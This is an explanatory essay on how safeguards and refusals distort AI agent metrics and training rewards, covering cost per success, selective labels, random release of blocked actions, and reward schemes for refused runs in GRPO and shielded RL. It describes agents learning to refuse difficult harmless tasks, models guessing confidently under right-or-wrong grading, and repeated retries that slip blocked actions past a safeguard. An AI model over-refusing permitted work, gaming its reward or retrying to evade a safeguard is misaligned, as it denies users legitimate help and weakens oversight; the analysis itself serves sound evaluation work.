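Evaluators increasingly report the cost of a success as well as the success rate. *When Success Rates Mislead*, from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, defines expected cost per success as the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. This corrects a weakness of success rates, which leave out the cost of each attempt. If a model breaks into a system in only 1% of attempts but each attempt costs $1, an attacker can expect to get in for about $100.

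Cheap refusals make this figure look better than it is. On Cybench, Sol had the lowest cost per solved puzzle of any model:

| Model | Total cost | Cost per solved puzzle | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.55 | $0.42 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | $42.47 | $1.16 | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $40.66 | $1.31 | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $36.63 | $1.43 | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $48.88 | $1.45 | 86.4% |
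| Claude Opus 4.8 | $94.58 | $3.18 | 76.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | $1.64 | undefined | 0% |

(Here a solved puzzle means three successful runs, so the cost of a single successful run is a third as much.)

An immediate refusal costs almost nothing and adds no success, so it barely changes either the total cost or the number of successes. Cost per success therefore mostly describes the tasks the agent attempted, much as a conditional rate does. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that, without its deployment safeguards, Sol's average cost per success was similar to or slightly higher than GPT-5.5's. Those tests used different challenges, but the result makes it doubtful that Sol is almost three times cheaper.

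Refusing can lower the cost per success by avoiding expensive failures. Failed runs often cost more than successful ones because the agent keeps trying until it reaches a limit. On one of Irregular's challenges, the average run cost $40.18 and the average successful run cost $7.15. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $101 per solved task and $664 per unsolved task.

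Suppose an agent with those costs solves 10 tasks and fails 10. It spends $7,650, or $765 per success. If it had refused 5 of the 10 tasks it failed, at no cost, it would have solved the same tasks for $4,330, or $433 per success. This would save the customer money. But a safeguard does not block tasks based on how likely the agent is to fail, so it can just as easily block tasks the agent would have solved cheaply, and the customer then has to pay someone else to do them.

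Cost per success also assumes that a user can keep buying attempts until one works. That makes sense when failure is partly luck, but a filter that reacts to the content of a puzzle will probably block it again. Sol had no success in three tries on at least 28 of the 39 puzzles, so 42 cents is not a realistic estimate of the cost of solving one of those.

### Trends on a dashboard

A company that tracks its agent's success rate every week may mistake a change in the denominator for a change in the agent. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem in a Microsoft experiment that moved a block of links higher up the MSN home page. Clicks on the block rose by 74%, but the change looked like a failure because displays of the block rose by 200%, so the share of displays that led to a click fell by 40%.

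An AI product can show the opposite pattern when it withholds some of its output. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit in the code editor Cursor. A new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Cursor achieved its aim of making fewer distracting suggestions, but a manager who saw only the acceptance rate could think that users were getting many more useful suggestions.

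A new safeguard can move an agent's success rate in either direction even if the model stays the same. Suppose it blocks R runs, of which a share b would have succeeded. The floor falls unless b is zero, because the agent loses bR successes. The ceiling rises unless b is one, because blocked failures now count as successes. The conditional rate rises if b is lower than the old success rate and falls if b is higher. It rises, for example, when the safeguard mostly blocks hard tasks.

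In this invented example, an agent receives 500 ordinary coding tasks and 500 security tasks each week. Before the second week, the company adds a safeguard that refuses 400 of the security tasks, and an unrelated update makes the model slightly worse.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks solved | 450 of 500 (90%) | 435 of 500 (87%) |
| Security tasks refused | 0 | 400 |
| Security tasks solved, of those attempted | 250 of 500 (50%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |
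| Floor | 70% | 48% |
| Conditional rate | 70% | 80% |
| Ceiling | 70% | 88% |

The conditional rate rose by 10 points even though the agent did worse on both kinds of task. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The rate rose because ordinary tasks, which are easier for this agent, increased from half to five sixths of the attempted runs.

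Without the update, the agent would have solved 500 of the 600 tasks it attempted in week 2, or 83%. The safeguard added 13 points to the conditional rate, and the update subtracted 3. The floor fell by 22 points, 20 of them because of the safeguard. An engineer who looked only at the floor might spend weeks searching for a serious fault in the model, and one who looked only at the conditional rate would probably conclude that the update had helped.

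The comparison is fairer if the two kinds of task have equal weight in both weeks. The rate for week 2 is then the average of 87% and 45%, or 66%, 4 points lower than in week 1. Even this comparison assumes that the 100 attempted security tasks are typical of all 500. If the safeguard let through mainly easy ones, the model has declined by more than 4 points.

The same reversal can happen without any refusals if users send a different mix of tasks. If they had sent 900 ordinary tasks and 100 security tasks in week 2, the slightly worse model would have scored 83% overall.

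In AI research, too, combined figures can hide losses. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be fairer about one attribute makes it less fair about others. The combined results showed no such side effect, but the ambiguous test questions alone showed significant losses in fairness on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

Splitting the data can also mislead if the change being tested affects who is in each group. In an experiment with a new ranking method on Microsoft's search engine Bing, Dmitriev and colleagues split users by whether they saw extra links under a search result. Visits per user rose in both groups but did not change significantly overall. The new method had moved some users out of the group that saw the links. These users were less active than the average in the group they left and more active than the average in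 the group they joined, so both averages rose. A safeguard can distort comparisons between "refused" and "not refused" runs in the same way, because it determines which runs belong to each group. Splitting an agent's runs by task type is safer if the company assigns the type before the run begins.

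## What blocked runs would have done

When a safeguard stops an agent from deleting a folder, nobody finds out whether the deletion would have destroyed someone's work or cleared away temporary files. A company that logs the block as "harm prevented" assumes the block was right. By contrast, *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, ends a run and counts it as unsuccessful if a guardrail rejects every action the agent proposes within a fixed number of tries. Neither label is based on evidence of what the blocked actions would have done.

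### Circular precision

Engineers usually judge a safeguard by its precision, the share of its blocks that stopped something harmful, and its recall, the share of all harmful actions that it blocked. Suppose a safeguard blocks 100 actions, 30 of them harmful, and misses another 10 harmful ones. Its precision is 30% and its recall is 75% (30 of 40). If every block is logged as harm prevented, measured precision rises to 100% and measured recall to 91% (100 of 110).

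With such a log, every safeguard has a recorded precision of 100%, because the labels come from the decisions they are supposed to check. Overblocking also raises recorded recall. If the safeguard became stricter and blocked 500 actions but still missed the same 10, its true precision would fall to 6%, while its recorded recall would rise to 98%.

Lenders have faced this problem for decades, because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. They call their attempts to estimate those missing outcomes "reject inference". *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the general problem. Its main example is bail, where a court can see whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released them.

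Missing outcomes make a looser safeguard harder to test than a stricter one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a small-loans company that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when an officer approved a loan that the AI would have rejected, but there were no such records for loans that an officer rejected and the AI would have approved. Similarly, a company can use old logs to test a stricter safeguard if it can recognise harm in the runs it allowed, but the logs can't show what a looser safeguard would let through. Anthropic made this harder-to-test kind of change when it loosened its biology safeguards in August.

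Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. An analyst starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, has the model reject more of them until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compares the model's results with that judge's. This works only if the judges see similar cases. A company with a strict safeguard in one product and a lenient one in another could try the same method, but the two products probably attract different users.

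### What happened when a lender approved people at random

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data from the online lender Monedo, which approved 1,967 applicants in Spain at random, including people it would normally have rejected. Of these randomly approved applicants, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of normally accepted applicants.

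These figures allow a rough check on the rejections. Monedo had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. At 30%, an overall bad rate of 66% implies that about 78% of the rejected applicants were bad risks, so more than one rejection in five was a mistake. (The study's main dataset has more accepted than rejected applicants, which can't be the lender's usual mix. Even if every rejected applicant in it were a bad risk, the overall rate would be only 58%.)

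The researchers also simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained its scoring model on the applicants it had accepted. Tests on accepted applicants suggested that about 1.4% of the loans the model approved would go bad. On a representative sample of applicants, the figure was about 21%.

### How retraining preserves mistakes

A developer who retrains a safeguard can leave out the cases it blocked, as payment firms often do. In his talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat, who worked on fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, describes a company that trains a fraud model, uses it to block suspicious charges, and a year later trains a replacement with the same method on newer data. The replacement performs much worse. Manapat blames the missing data and rejects the popular explanation that fraudsters had adapted. The old model had blocked most of the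 obvious fraud, so the new one had few examples to learn from.

The other option is to keep the blocked cases and label them all as harmful, which trains the new safeguard to repeat the old one's mistakes. If a classifier blocks every request that contains the word "pathogen", and the developer treats those blocks as confirmed threats, the next version will learn to treat any request containing the word as a threat. It will then block the same requests, producing more "confirmed" examples. User complaints could break the cycle, but only if someone reads them and corrects the labels.

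*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such effects, calls this kind of dependence on earlier decisions a model feedback loop. A model in such a loop can still improve, as the retrained model did in Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation when the lender collected more data. But it never performed as well as a model trained on the outcomes of all applicants, and its share of bad loans was about 6 percentage points higher on average.

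The direction of the drift depends on which mistakes the developer can see. If nobody reviews blocks, the visible mistakes are harmful actions that got through, and each one is a reason to make the safeguard stricter. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a study of AI agents that check credit applications, describes the reverse case. Analysts review every case the agent flags but only 5% of those it clears, so they see every false alarm but few of the wrongly cleared cases. If the agent clears 480 cases in a round of 500 and 10 of those are mistakes, the analysts will find one every two rounds on average. An automatic process that responds to visible mistakes would tend to loosen the checks.

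### Letting a few through

Manapat's remedy is to let a small random share of the blocked cases through and see what happens. Each case that passes then stands in for similar cases that did not. If a charge had a 1 in 20 chance of passing, it counts as 20 charges. This method is called inverse probability weighting, and the formula is:

Estimated number of harmful cases = Σ (yᵢ / pᵢ)

The sum covers every case that passed, pᵢ is the probability that case i would pass, and yᵢ is 1 if case i proved harmful and 0 if not.

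In one of Manapat's invented examples, a company processes a million payments. Its model gives 900,000 of them a low risk score, and the company lets them through. Of these, 10,000 are fraudulent. The other 100,000 have high scores. The company would normally block them all, but it releases 5% at random, and 4,000 of those 5,000 are fraudulent.

- Precision is 4,000 / 5,000, or 80%.
- The estimated number of frauds among all the high-scoring payments is 4,000 / 0.05, or 80,000.
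- Recall is 80,000 / (80,000 + 10,000), or 89%.

With 5,000 released payments, chance would move the precision estimate by only about one percentage point either way. But the company knowingly let 4,000 frauds through to get that estimate.

To reduce that cost, Manapat suggests releasing more payments near the blocking threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. The weights then differ, as in this smaller example of four payments that passed:

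| Risk score | Chance of passing | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | Legitimate |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Fraud |

If the company blocks everything above 50, the blocked payments have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 56%. All fraud has a total weight of 6, so recall is 5 out of 6, or 83%. Raising the threshold to 62 would increase precision to 100% and leave recall at 83%. Four payments are far too few to act on, but with enough data a company could compare thresholds this way without deploying them. It could also train the next model on the weighted cases.

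The method has worked at scale for lower-stakes decisions. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) describes how a payment company uses it to choose small adjustments that make banks more likely to approve a payment. Over a year of tests, the weighted estimates correlated at above 0.8 with the results of live experiments, but they became stable only after about a million transactions.

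Weighting can't help with cases that had no chance of passing. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 loan applications to the American lender LendingClub from 2012. None of the 180,903 applications from people with credit scores below 660 led to a loan, so there were no loans in that group to weight. Very small chances of passing make estimates unstable, because a payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000 payments. Manapat found that Stripe's estimates jumped whenever one of these payments entered or left the 90-day period it was measuring.

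A company that didn't randomise has to estimate each case's chance of passing from its records. This can fail if the decision-maker knew something the records leave out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes this problem with judges, and it also arises when a user turns down an agent's action because of something they never typed.

Statisticians can sometimes work around this with a "shadow variable", a fact that helps predict the outcome but had no influence on the decision once the outcome and the other recorded facts are taken into account. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for one in two credit datasets and found none usable. He argues that this is expected when the decision-maker scores applicants on the same characteristics to predict the same outcome. Safeguards probably have the same problem, since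 a well-designed classifier would already use anything in a request that helps predict harm.

### Why agents are different

Random release suits card payments because each mistake can lose only a limited amount of money. Manapat imagines a risk team budgeting $10,000 a month for losses from fraud it deliberately lets through. The harm from an agent's mistake may have no such limit. If a safeguard blocks an agent from wiping a company's database or helping to make a biological weapon, releasing one attempt in twenty could do harm that outweighs the value of the measurement.

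An attacker who can retry a blocked action, with a new 5% chance of release each time, has a better than even chance of getting it through within 14 attempts and a 90% chance within 45. Agents often retry denied tool calls even when no attacker is involved. Manapat warns that repeated attempts on one card are not independent, which also makes the statistics unreliable, and recommends making one random choice for the whole payment session. An agent's operator would similarly have to make that choice once per run, or even once per user, and a released run could then carry out several harmful actions.

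Many companies also block too few actions to learn much from releasing a sample. If a safeguard blocks 200 actions a week and the company releases 5% of them, it sees 10 outcomes. If 8 are harmful, the safeguard's true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and the company would have allowed those eight harmful actions.

There is a reasonable case for random release when an action is low-stakes and easy to undo, such as creating a draft or editing a file that has a backup. But the results wouldn't show how precise the safeguard is on dangerous actions, for the same reason that LendingClub's records show nothing about applicants who scored below 660.

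### Sandboxes and reviewers

Running a blocked action in a sandbox, a copy of the environment where it can't affect anything real, is a safer way to see what it would have done. *LEANGUARD* (2026) shows how much this can change the count of harms prevented. Its guard, which checks an agent's tool calls against a formal version of a company's policy, stopped 1,702 calls on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. When the researchers ran the agents without the guard and replayed the results, they found at least 33 forbidden calls that had changed the system's data.

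The 1,702 calls come from two guarded versions of the test and the 33 from one unguarded version, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. Some of the stopped calls may have been repeat attempts, and others would have failed anyway or changed nothing. A dashboard that counted 1,702 harms prevented would have greatly exaggerated the guard's effect. Even the 33 calls only broke the written policy, and whether they would have hurt a customer depends on whether the policy was sensible.

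A developer can also estimate a guard's overall effect without judging individual blocks, by running the same tasks with and without the guard. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), agents made unsafe tool calls in 10.6% of 1,600 unguarded runs. Guardrails raised the share of safe runs from 89.4% to as much as 92.9%, or about 56 more safe runs per 1,600. This increase is a better estimate of harm prevented than the number of blocks, though it applies only to the tasks in the test.

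Sandboxes work best when the harm happens inside the system, as with a deleted file or a wrong refund. They are much less useful when the blocked output is information. Replaying a request for instructions on growing a pathogen would show whether the model gives them, but not what the user would do next. A sandbox may also lack the real data or the other people whose reactions determine the outcome.

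Human reviewers can consider intentions and context that a sandbox leaves out. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), if an agent keeps proposing a rule-breaking call until its retries run out, the guardrail blocks it permanently and sends a person the full history. The reviewer still sees a prediction rather than an outcome, and may tend to agree with the guardrail. Showing reviewers a mix of blocked and allowed cases without the guardrail's decisions would reduce that bias.

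Random sampling is safe here because reviewing a case doesn't release it. If reviewers examine 5% of blocks at random, each one can count as 20, as in Manapat's example. The resulting precision estimate depends on the reviewers' judgement, but at least the labels don't come from the safeguard itself. The sample should also include allowed runs, because harm can go unnoticed in those too. *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 hypothetical card frauds. The payment network declines 4,000, nobody reports another 2,000, 1,500 reports arrive too late for training, and about 200 have the wrong label, which leaves only 2,300 for training the next model.

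Developers can also write test cases where they know the right answer in advance. *AgentBoundary* (2026) turns one task into four versions by separately varying whether it looks risky and whether the agent is allowed to do it. Adding a check just before each action improved agents' performance on harmless tasks that look risky by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and safety on disguised malicious tasks by 5.4 points. Test cases like these can show what kinds of mistakes a safeguard makes, but its precision in real use also depends on how often each kind of request comes up.

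### When a customer stops replying

Customer-service companies have a similar gap in their records when a customer leaves without saying whether the agent helped. The software company Intercom charges businesses 99 cents for each customer-service ticket its AI agent Fin resolves, according to Sacra's *Fin Incentivizes Instant Chat Resolution*, so what a business pays depends on which tickets are labeled resolved.

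Intercom's team said in a 2025 reply in the community forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* that it bills a conversation as resolved when the user "gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help". A resolution is confirmed if the customer indicates that the answer helped, or assumed if the customer goes quiet. A commenter in another thread, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, says an assumed resolution requires 24 hours of silence after Fin's last reply.

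Suppose Fin tells a customer "I can't help with that", and the customer gives up without asking for more help. This counts as a resolution if a refusal is an "answer", which the team's wording leaves unclear. Containment, another common industry measure, is usually the share of conversations that never reach a human. By that definition, this conversation counts as a success.

Wrong answers can also count as resolutions. A business customer who posts as bosbeest complained of being billed even though staff had noticed Fin's error and corrected it before the user could ask for a person. Intercom had said at an event that a reply from staff would prevent the charge, but its team later said that statement was a mistake. Confirmed resolutions aren't fully reliable either. In *Is there a way to make FIN AI to not abruptly close*, a member of Intercom's support staff explains that a reply such as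 "ok thanks" can be enough to close a conversation as confirmed.

A customer's silence is often a good sign, since people who get what they need rarely write back to say so. Charging per resolution also gives Intercom a reason to make Fin useful, and a customer who is refused can ask for a person, which cancels the charge. But *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* (2026) reports that many of the assumed resolutions at its author's company were actually unresolved, mostly on complex or personal questions. Intercom's glossary entry, *Autonomous Resolution*, is stricter than the billing rule because it requires the agent to confirm the result with the customer.

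Businesses can check some of these labels by counting how many customers come back. A user requested this measure in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), and Intercom's forum now marks the request as released. Intercom also removes the charge if a customer reopens the same conversation, according to *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a question about customers who phone or email instead. A business could also ask a random 5% of silent customers whether they got what they needed, without the danger of releasing blocked actions. Some won't answer, though, and those who gave up on the company may be the least likely to reply.

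## How a refused run is turned into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every run the model learns from, so a developer has to decide what reward to give a refused run. That choice affects how often the next model refuses.

### When trying pays

Suppose a correct result earns C, a wrong result earns W and a refusal earns F, where C is larger than W. An agent whose chance of success is p can expect pC + (1 − p)W if it tries and F if it refuses. Trying pays when

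pC + (1 − p)W > F

or, after rearranging,

p > (F − W) / (C − W)

An agent that maximises its reward will try tasks on which its chance of success is above this threshold and refuse the rest.

| Correct (C) | Wrong (W) | Refused (F) | Threshold | What pays best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Always refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Try if success is likelier than failure |
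| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | Try if success is likelier than failure |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.75 | Try if success is at least three times as likely as failure |

A developer may take the reward directly from a log that labels each run as either a success or a failure. The agent then earns the most reward by never refusing if refusals are labeled failures, and by always refusing if they are labeled successes.

The effect of a 0 reward for refusing depends on what a wrong result earns. A refusal is tied for the worst outcome if a wrong result also earns 0. If a wrong result earns −1 and a correct one earns 1, a refusal falls halfway between them, and refusing earns more on average than attempting when the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor's edit-suggestion model learned when to stay silent from rewards built on this kind of threshold.

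Some reward schemes score a missing answer lower than a wrong one. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) describes a search agent that receives −1 if it reaches its turn limit without submitting an answer. If a wrong answer receives about 0, an agent that has found nothing scores higher by guessing than by not answering.

The reward can also include a penalty for effort. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for coding agents, describes one that grows with the number of tokens, tool calls and turns in a run. If the average penalty for trying is k, the threshold rises to (F − W + k) / (C − W). With C = 1, W = F = 0 and k = 0.1, giving up at once has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below 10%. A reward that seems never to favour refusal may therefore favour it on the hardest tasks.

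The formula contains the agent's chance of success but nothing about harm. An agent that is sure it can write working malware has a p close to 1, so it will try under every scheme in the table except the one that always rewards refusal. A reward that teaches safety refusals has to depend on the task as well as the result.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use scoring that gives 0 to both wrong answers and abstentions to explain why models confidently state falsehoods. When they asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

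"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the right answer. A model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, because some guesses will be right and the wrong ones lose no points. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper are graded this way. One of them is SWE-bench, where a model has to fix faults in real software and the grader checks whether the fix passes the tests.

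"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the target is t, a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points. Answering then has a positive expected score only when the model's chance of being correct is above t. For a target of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Stating the target matters because models that differ in how cautious they are would otherwise each do best under a different hidden penalty.

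The argument about incentives also applies to safety refusals. If refusing earns no more than failing, a model gains nothing by refusing, whether it lacks the answer or classifies the request as dangerous. A confidence target doesn't fix this for safety refusals, because it makes a model abstain only when its confidence is low, and a model can have high confidence in its answer to a harmful request. Kalai and colleagues also mostly discuss benchmarks, and a developer can train with a different reward. For coding agents, though, "the tests pass" is convenient as both a benchmark score and a training reward.

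### One group of eight runs

Many developers train agents with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, credits to the DeepSeekMath paper. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each run with the others:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

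The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes behaviour from runs with a positive advantage more likely and behaviour from runs with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times. Three runs are correct and earn 1, three are wrong and earn 0, and two end in refusal.

| Treatment of the two refusals | Group mean | Each correct run | Each wrong run | Each refusal |
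|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Score them 1 | 0.625 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| Score them 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.15 | −1.15 | 0 |
| Drop them | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | no update |
| Count them as 0 in the mean, but do not train on them | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 | no update |

Scoring a refusal 0 discourages it as much as a wrong answer, and scoring it 1 encourages it as much as a correct one. The last row is based on how *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) treats unfinished runs of a research agent, except that the paper gives them a small negative reward instead of 0. The model learns nothing directly from the refusals, but they lower the mean, so the attempts look better by comparison. The six attempts have a combined advantage of about +1.5, which encourages the model to attempt tasks.

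A score of 0.5 gives refusals zero advantage here only because half of the attempts in this group succeeded. Each refusal would have had an advantage of +0.71 if one attempt had been correct and five wrong, and −0.71 if five had been correct and one wrong. A score of 0.5 therefore encourages refusal on hard tasks and discourages it on easy ones, as the threshold rule predicts.

Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for correct, refused and wrong runs give the same advantages, since they are the same scale stretched and shifted. *TruthRL* (2025), which trains models to abstain when they do not know, uses these rewards and treats any group with an abstention and at least one correct answer as discouraging abstention, but the group with one correct and five wrong answers encourages it. This may help explain why *KARL* (2026) found that fixed rewards of this kind can drive a model into excessive abstention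 early in training, and why the size of the abstention reward matters so much in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026).

### How a small bonus becomes a large one

Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small reward for refusing much stronger than the developer intended. If seven attempts fail and earn 0 and one refusal earns 0.1, the refusal's advantage is +2.65. It would still be +2.65 if the refusal had earned 0.01, and a correct answer among seven failures would get the same advantage. The size of the bonus has no effect in these cases because the formula measures how unusual a reward is within its group.

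Dividing by the group's standard deviation can favor refusal even when trying is better under the threshold rule. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0, refusing earns 0.1, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success. Trying then has twice the expected reward of refusing. But in groups of seven attempts and one refusal, the refusal's advantage averages about +0.3. In about one group in five, every attempt fails, and the refusal's large positive advantage there outweighs its negative advantages in the other groups. Without the division, its average advantage would be slightly negative, as it should be.

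Cursor leaves out the division for a closely related reason. The company says that when every run in a group is equally correct, dividing by the standard deviation gives small differences in behaviour far too much weight.

### Dropping a run is not neutral

A developer who does not know whether a refusal was right may prefer to drop it. The refusal then has zero advantage, just as it would if it had earned the average reward of the attempted runs. With rewards of 1 and 0, that average is the conditional success rate, so dropping refusals relies on the same assumption about them as using that rate.

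Dropping refused runs does no harm in the special case where all attempts have the same chance of success from start to finish. *Cliff* (2026) notes in its analysis of GRPO that the advantages in a group add up to zero. The successes and failures therefore balance, and training neither encourages nor discourages trying as such.

But agents usually find out during a run how well it is going. Suppose the agent refuses partway through two of the three runs that were going to fail. The group now has three correct runs, one wrong run and four refusals. With the refusals dropped, each correct run has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong run has −1.73. By refusing, the agent avoided the advantage of −1 that each of the two abandoned runs would have had if it had carried on and failed.

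The incentive to give up also gets stronger as the agent acts on it. If a refusal receives the average reward of the remaining runs, giving up earns a higher expected reward than finishing whenever a run's chance of success is below that average. Abandoning the two runs raised the average from 50% to 75%, although the agent solved no more tasks. A run with a 60% chance of success is now below the average, so the agent does better by giving up on it. The process stops only when no failures are left, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within the group. An agent could learn this way to say "I can't help with that" when given difficult but harmless tasks.

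### Rewards that depend on the task

If developers know which training tasks are harmful, they can reverse the reward for those tasks so that the agent is rewarded for refusing. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for agents that use tools. To be rewarded on a malicious request, the agent must refuse clearly and make no tool call, because agents sometimes call a forbidden tool and then refuse in words. For sensitive operations, the agent must ask the user for approval.

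Labels on training tasks don't remove the trade-off, because the agent still has to guess which kind of task it has been given. Let h be the chance that a task is harmful. On harmful tasks, refusing earns 1 and trying earns −1. On legitimate tasks, a correct result earns 1, and both a wrong result and a refusal earn 0. Trying is then worth (1 − h)p − h and refusing is worth h, so trying pays when

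h < p / (2 + p)

Under the same reward, an agent with an 80% chance of completing legitimate work should refuse once it thinks a task is more than 29% likely to be harmful, while an agent with a 20% chance should refuse above 9%. The weaker agent's threshold is lower because it gives up less expected reward by refusing. Over-refusal would therefore tend to be worst on difficult legitimate tasks.

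In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) argue that a single outcome score hides the difference between an agent that refuses at once and one that follows an attacker's instructions for a while before it stops. They give the agent a refusal tool that ends the run and records a reason. This makes refusing one of the actions the agent can choose, and the tool call makes a refusal easy to find in a log.

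Their reward instead comes from a judge model that compares each task's four runs in pairs. A run earns 1 for each comparison it wins and 0.5 for each tie. The invented example below shows what this changes in a prompt-injection test. It omits the smaller reward terms for correct formatting and brevity.

| Run | Reward if only a completed attack counts | Advantage | Comparisons won | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
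| Refuses at once | 1 | +0.58 | 3 | +1.34 |
| Opens a sensitive page, then refuses | 1 | +0.58 | 2 | +0.45 |
| Starts entering a password, then refuses | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Completes the attack | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

Training on the outcome score would encourage the agent to start entering the password and then stop, while training on the comparisons would discourage this. However, a ranking only shows which run was better, so if all four runs completed the attack and the judge ranked one first for a trivial reason, that run would still get the top reward. The judge's rankings also determine when refusing is rewarded over helping, so any bias towards caution directly affects the reward.

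### When a safeguard replaces the action

When a safeguard blocks an agent's action, what the agent proposed differs from what happened, so it is unclear which of the two the reward should apply to. This question doesn't arise when the model itself refuses.

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning faced this question well before language-model agents. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places a program called a shield between the agent and its environment. The shield replaces only actions that could lead to a breach of a written safety rule. In one example, an agent controls the valve of a water tank that must hold less than 100 litres. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds and can let in 2 litres a second, so the shield prevents the agent from opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

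The agent learns from the replacement action and its reward as usual. For the action it originally proposed, Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options. The developer can punish the proposal, so that the agent learns to avoid it without ever carrying it out. Or the developer can give the proposal the same reward as its replacement, but unsafe proposals then carry no penalty and can become part of the agent's best strategy. In either case, the shield has to stay on after training, because even punishment does not guarantee that the agent will stop proposing unsafe actions.

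Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested four ways of recording such a step on a simulated drone, with five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each:

- the proposed action with the reward that followed
- the proposed action with a penalty added
- the executed action with its reward
- both the penalised proposal and the executed action

Adding a penalty to the proposed action produced the highest rewards and the fewest interventions. Recording the executed action often worked badly with algorithms designed to learn from the agent's own choices, because the agent had not chosen that action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, nevertheless recommends training the critic, which estimates how good actions are, on what was executed. Both views are reasonable, because the critic has to learn from what really happened, while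 any correction to the agent's choices has to be based on what it chose.

Whether penalties help is unsettled. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to visit two areas without hitting a moving opponent. The only version that found the best route had no penalties, but it also let the agent rank three actions at a time so that the shield could pick the best safe one. Krasowski and colleagues warn that in other settings penalties may need careful tuning or may not work at all. Both studies used small simulated worlds in which a program could work out which actions were safe, but a classifier that reads requests about biology can't determine safety as reliably.

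In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents trained with a shield that blocked unsafe actions without giving feedback did not learn the safety rules. Once the shield was removed, they broke the rules more often than agents that had trained without one. Another version of the shield gave the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked action.

Safeguards for language-model agents usually do not choose a replacement for an unsafe action. *MENTOR* (2026) describes two kinds of shield for tool calls. One blocks the call and returns a message with advice, and the other changes the probabilities of the next words so that the model cannot write the unsafe call. A developer who trains on runs that used the second kind has no blocked call to penalise, because the log contains only safe calls.

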